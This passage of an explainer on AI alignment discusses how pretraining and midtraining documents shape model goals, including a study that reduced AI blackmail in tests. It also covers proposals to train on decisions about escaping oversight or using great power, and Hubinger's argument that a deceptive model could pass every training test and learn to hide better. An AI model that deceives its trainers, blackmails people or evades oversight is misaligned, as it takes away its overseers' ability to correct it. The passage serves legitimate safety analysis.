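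In effect, pretraining changes the programming language in which the model's goals are written. If that language has a built-in command for "be honest", honesty is a short program. If the pretraining text is full of stories about machines that deceive their makers, deception may become easy to express too. Comparing the code lengths of goals without looking at the pretraining data therefore leaves out much of what determines those lengths.

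If this is right, changing the text a model is trained on should change how it behaves later, but the evidence is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents and stories about well-behaved AIs, which sharply reduced blackmail in a test that didn't resemble the stories. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, however, found more limited effects from using documents about aligned or misaligned AI in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The choice of documents affected the model's behavior on tests similar to the documents, but it mattered less on tests that were less similar. On more realistic tests, in which the model chatted or acted as an agent, the two kinds of documents led to similar scores.

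OpenAI describes these results as early and expects that other versions of the method might generalize better. The two studies used different models, documents and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Together, the studies suggest that developers can shape a language model's prior through its training documents but can't yet assume the effect will carry over to the situations they care about.

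### Broadening the training set

A more direct approach is to train models on the decisions that matter most. *Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests adding decisions about whether to escape human oversight, how to use great power if the model ever gained it, and how to understand its own identity and goals. It also suggests presenting decisions in more varied contexts. Like moving the coin, these changes add cases where the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different actions.

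The proposal includes a warning that such training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system that reasons in general ways. A model might learn that its training scenarios are false, or that their lessons conflict with what its other training rewards. According to the proposal, the method is likely to be useful only if the two kinds of training are consistent. In the discussion of *Broadening the training set for alignment*, one participant favors training ethical judgment into the weights as well as putting principles in the prompt, since a capable model might ignore a prompt it dislikes.

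Hubinger's argument raises a harder problem because it assumes very broad training, and a deceptive model that understands the training scenarios would still give the right answers in all of them. Hubinger expects that developers could catch some early deceptive models by staging fake opportunities to misbehave, but that penalizing those models might only make them more cautious about when to act. The regret-based guarantee has the same gap because it covers only situations that developers can include in training and reward correctly, and nobody can let a model really take over the world and then correct it.

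Broader training is therefore more likely to help with goal misgeneralization like CoinRun's than with deception. In CoinRun, the wrong goal shows up in the agent's behavior as soon as someone moves the coin. A model that behaves well only while it believes it is in training could pass every such test, so developers would also need evidence from inside the network. Hubinger recommends looking for that evidence early in training, before a model has any reason to hide its goals.
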